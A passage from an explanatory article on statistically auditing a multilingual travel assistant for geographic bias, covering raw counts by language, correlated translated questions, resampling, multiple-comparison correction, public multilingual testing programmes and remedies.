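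The travel audit could have the same problem. African cities might make up 3% of the recommendations in both Spanish and Korean, but appear mostly in answers about beach holidays in one language and about wildlife in the other. So the auditor also reports how closely the results for each shared question match between languages.

Kumar's study also shows why it helps to plant a known effect. When Kumar added a shift of 0.06 to the reworded English scores, the test detected it 94% of the time, compared with only 19% for a shift of 0.02. Detecting the smaller shift reliably would take about 850 items per language. Kumar also deliberately added labelling mistakes to the program, such as reading one benchmark's labels backwards. No error message appeared, and every difference between languages then looked like chance.

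### Publish the raw counts

The table shows the travel assistant's results, with own-country and foreign cities separated, as in CROQ. The last two columns cover only foreign cities, so the catalogue share varies by language.

| Language | Refusals | Garbled answers | No city | Own-country cities | Foreign cities | African cities among the foreign | Expected from catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
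| Spanish | 10 | 5 | 285 | 360 | 840 | 25 (3.0%) | 11.8% |
| Hindi | 20 | 40 | 240 | 700 | 500 | 10 (2.0%) | 10.5% |
| Korean | 10 | 10 | 280 | 300 | 900 | 27 (3.0%) | 10.2% |
| Swahili | 30 | 120 | 200 | 750 | 400 | 32 (8.0%) | 8.6% |

Among foreign cities, African ones get between a fifth and a third of their expected share of recommendations in Spanish, Hindi and Korean, and nearly all of it in Swahili. The claim that the assistant under-recommends foreign African cities therefore holds in three of the four languages. Combining the languages would hide this. African cities would have 844 of 4,750 recommendations, or 18%, well above their 10% of the catalogue, and the company could announce that its assistant favours Africa. But 750 of the 844 are Swahili recommendations for cities in countries where Swahili is official, such as Kenya and Tanzania.

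The raw counts also show that the assistant gave 120 garbled answers in Swahili and five in Spanish, a problem the audit wasn't designed to detect. The percentages alone would make Swahili look like the assistant's best language. Readers who prefer tourist arrivals as the reference can also use the counts to recalculate the result.

### Translated questions are not independent

Asking the 120 shared questions in four languages is much less informative than asking 480 different questions. A question about museums tends to bring up Paris in any language, and an ambiguous question often stays ambiguous after translation.

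CROQ has the same issue on a larger scale. Its 1,320 questions in 24 languages give 31,680 answers per model. The design effect is the factor by which correlation between answers increases the variance of an average. If each question has *m* answers and any two of them have a correlation of *ρ*,

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With an assumed correlation of 0.3, this is 1 + 23 × 0.3 = 7.9. The 31,680 answers are then equivalent to about 31,680 / 7.9 ≈ 4,010 independent ones, and the margin of error is 2.8 times as wide as it would be if all the answers were independent. This result depends heavily on the assumed correlation, since 0.1 would give the equivalent of 9,600 independent answers and 0.5 only about 2,530.

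Adding languages does little to make the overall average more precise. With a correlation of 0.3, translating the 1,320 questions into every language in the world would give no more information than 4,400 independent answers, while writing another 1,320 questions would double the information. An auditor with a fixed budget who wants a precise average should therefore spend it on new questions, although only more languages can show how the assistant treats speakers of those languages.

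Using the same questions in two languages makes the comparison between them more precise, because whatever is peculiar to a question affects both languages and partly cancels out. If scores on the same question have a correlation of 0.3 between the two languages, the variance of the difference is 30% lower than with separate questions. This is the main statistical reason to translate some questions.

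### Resample by question

The auditor can resample whole questions to get an interval without guessing the correlation between answers to the same question. For the Spanish result, a program draws 150 questions at random from the 150 Spanish ones, putting each back after drawing it, so some questions come up several times and others not at all. It takes all ten answers to each question it draws, calculates the African share and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. When the auditor compares languages, the program draws all translations of a question together. Feng and colleagues used the same approach, resampling groups of outputs that shared a model and an occupation.

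If the auditor treated the 840 foreign recommendations in Spanish as independent, the interval around 3.0% would run from 1.8% to 4.1%. But they come from 150 questions, or about 5.6 per question. If recommendations from the same question have a correlation of 0.3, resampling by question would give roughly 1.2% to 4.8%. The upper end is still below 5.9%, half the expected share, so the claim holds. It also holds in Korean, but only narrowly.

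### Correct for many countries at once

After testing the main claim, the auditor will probably want to look at individual countries. 190 countries and four languages make 760 comparisons. At the usual 5% significance level, about 38 would look significant even if the assistant matched the catalogue perfectly.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. For each comparison, the auditor calculates a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if only chance were at work, and ranks them from smallest to largest. If there are *M* comparisons and the tolerated share of false alarms is *q*, the auditor finds the largest rank *k* for which

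*p_k* ≤ *kq* / *M*

and reports the first *k* findings. With *M* = 760 and *q* = 5%, the limit at rank 40 is about 0.0026. If the 40th p-value is below this limit and no later one meets its own, the auditor reports 40 findings and expects about two of them to be false. Kumar applied this correction to the 70 combinations of model and language, and 28 of the drops remained significant. The procedure's guarantee doesn't strictly cover every kind of dependence between tests, and countries' shares do depend on one another, because a gain for one is a loss for the rest.

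The correction can't make up for a lack of data. If the assistant followed the reference, a country with one city in the catalogue would get about one Spanish recommendation on average, and it would get none about 37% of the time even if the answers were independent. The auditor can combine several small countries into a region, as in the claim about Africa, but has to define the regions in the plan.

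### What testing programmes do now

The public programmes closest to this design look for stereotypes, unsafe answers and missed taboos. They don't count countries, but they have useful experience with languages and local experts.

Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, ran a multicultural red-teaming challenge with the non-profit Humane Intelligence in late 2024. In red teaming, people try to make a system fail. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 experts from nine Asian countries tested four models in English and a regional language, and more than 300 people took part online. Experts from each country first agreed on which biases mattered there. The Indian experts added caste to the list, and the South Korean experts added physical appearance. The participants then wrote prompts as ordinary users would, without trying to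 trick the models.

The experts submitted 2,209 answers as biased, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them. Of the accepted answers, 86.1% took only one prompt to elicit. Biased answers were especially easy to elicit with flattering questions, such as which Chinese city is the richest or which South Korean province has the most attractive people. This supports recording favourable portrayals as well as hostile ones, as the travel audit did.

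Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the accepted cases, but we can't conclude that models fail more often in them, because the report doesn't give the total number of attempts in each language and participants tested different issues in the English and regional sessions. IMDA calls the results indicative. Red teaming can show that a failure exists, but an audit needs a planned sample to estimate how common it is. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a later round in which over 80 participants from 14 countries tested for data leaks instead of cultural bias.

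Government institutes have also jointly tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes the exercise, which Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), covers languages including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The models were Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, according to Korea AISI, South Korea's AI safety institute. Its summary lists three lessons: scoring is inherently subjective, translation is imperfect, and automatic evaluation has limits. All three also apply to the travel audit, which is why it uses native speakers to check samples.

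The network behind these tests has dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI (2026) lists ten members, including Kenya, the European Union and the United States.

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers newer models and has 5,500 test cases for ten country-language pairs, all checked by native speakers. Some cases hide a cultural mistake in an ordinary request. For example, a Turkish user asks for help with a larger task and mentions in passing a plan to throw away bread, which many people in Turkey consider disrespectful. Ten leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, identified such problems 83.2% of the time in short, direct questions but only 49.9% within a larger task. So a model can answer a direct question about a custom correctly and still fail to take the custom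 into account in a larger task, which a test using only direct questions would miss.

The models detected 69.5% of the hidden problems in the American cases and 37.7% in the Indian ones. As Choi and colleagues acknowledge, the effects of country and language can't be separated because each country was paired with one language. They also tested 27 models built for particular countries. Of the seven that complied with fewer than 35% of harmful requests, four produced irrelevant or incoherent replies more often than proper refusals. These four looked safe mainly because they failed to process the requests correctly. This is a strong reason to count refusals separately from irrelevant or incoherent replies.

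AI companies' own safety work also seems limited outside English. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, states that safety training rarely takes place in other languages, and that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of them. Developers have strong reasons to test for the weapons and cyberattack risks it covers, so they probably don't test country mentions more thoroughly. They could publish the number of refusals, garbled answers and country mentions for each language in their system cards.

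### Choose a remedy that fits the finding

A low count of African cities can have several causes, which the other measurements and the controls help to narrow down.

| Finding | Likely problem | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Good descriptions of Dakar on request, but few recommendations | The assistant's default choice | Have it list several suitable cities before it recommends one |
| Wrong museums even when the question names Dakar | Missing knowledge | Supply checked facts about each city |
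| Less favourable answers for Dakar than for a comparable city | Valence | Fine-tune on examples that treat both cities alike |
| A customer in Nairobi gets answers meant for Seoul when asking in Korean | Localisation | Use the stated location when the question depends on it |
| A gap that appears with only one wording | The test | Write more questions and leave the assistant alone |

Suppose the travel assistant describes most African cities correctly when asked. Adding training data about Africa would then cost money without fixing the problem, so the company instead has the assistant pick five cities from the catalogue that suit the customer and then recommend one.

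The auditor repeats the audit with the same reference and threshold. Half of the questions are new, because the developers may have adjusted the assistant to do well on the old ones. The other half come from the first audit, so that the auditor can compare the results directly.

Suppose the African share of foreign recommendations in Spanish rises from 3% to 11%. The company has met its target, but the other records show three side effects. Marrakesh and Cape Town account for nine in ten of the African recommendations. Of the museums the assistant mentions, 8% don't exist, up from 2%. Most of the added African recommendations replaced cities in Southeast Asia, while Paris and London come up as often as before. The company would have to check museums against a list, change how the assistant chooses among the five cities, and test again.

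The retest also needs questions whose answers should stay the same in substance. The assistant should still say that the Prado is in Madrid, and it shouldn't start adding facts about Senegal to a packing list for a beach holiday. The auditor also compares refusals and garbled answers in all four languages, since a change that helps in Spanish could make the Swahili answers worse.

Companies update their models often, so it helps if an audit can be repeated with few queries. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that selects the next queries expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty the most. In a test on a hate-speech classifier that the researchers had deliberately made biased, it estimated the gap in accuracy between groups to within 0.02 after 144 queries, compared with 5,956 for ordinary stratified sampling. With an unaltered GPT-4.1-mini,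 it needed 340 queries instead of 1,748, about 80% fewer. Both tests used systems that score each text, and the method would need changes before it could choose questions for an assistant that answers in free text.
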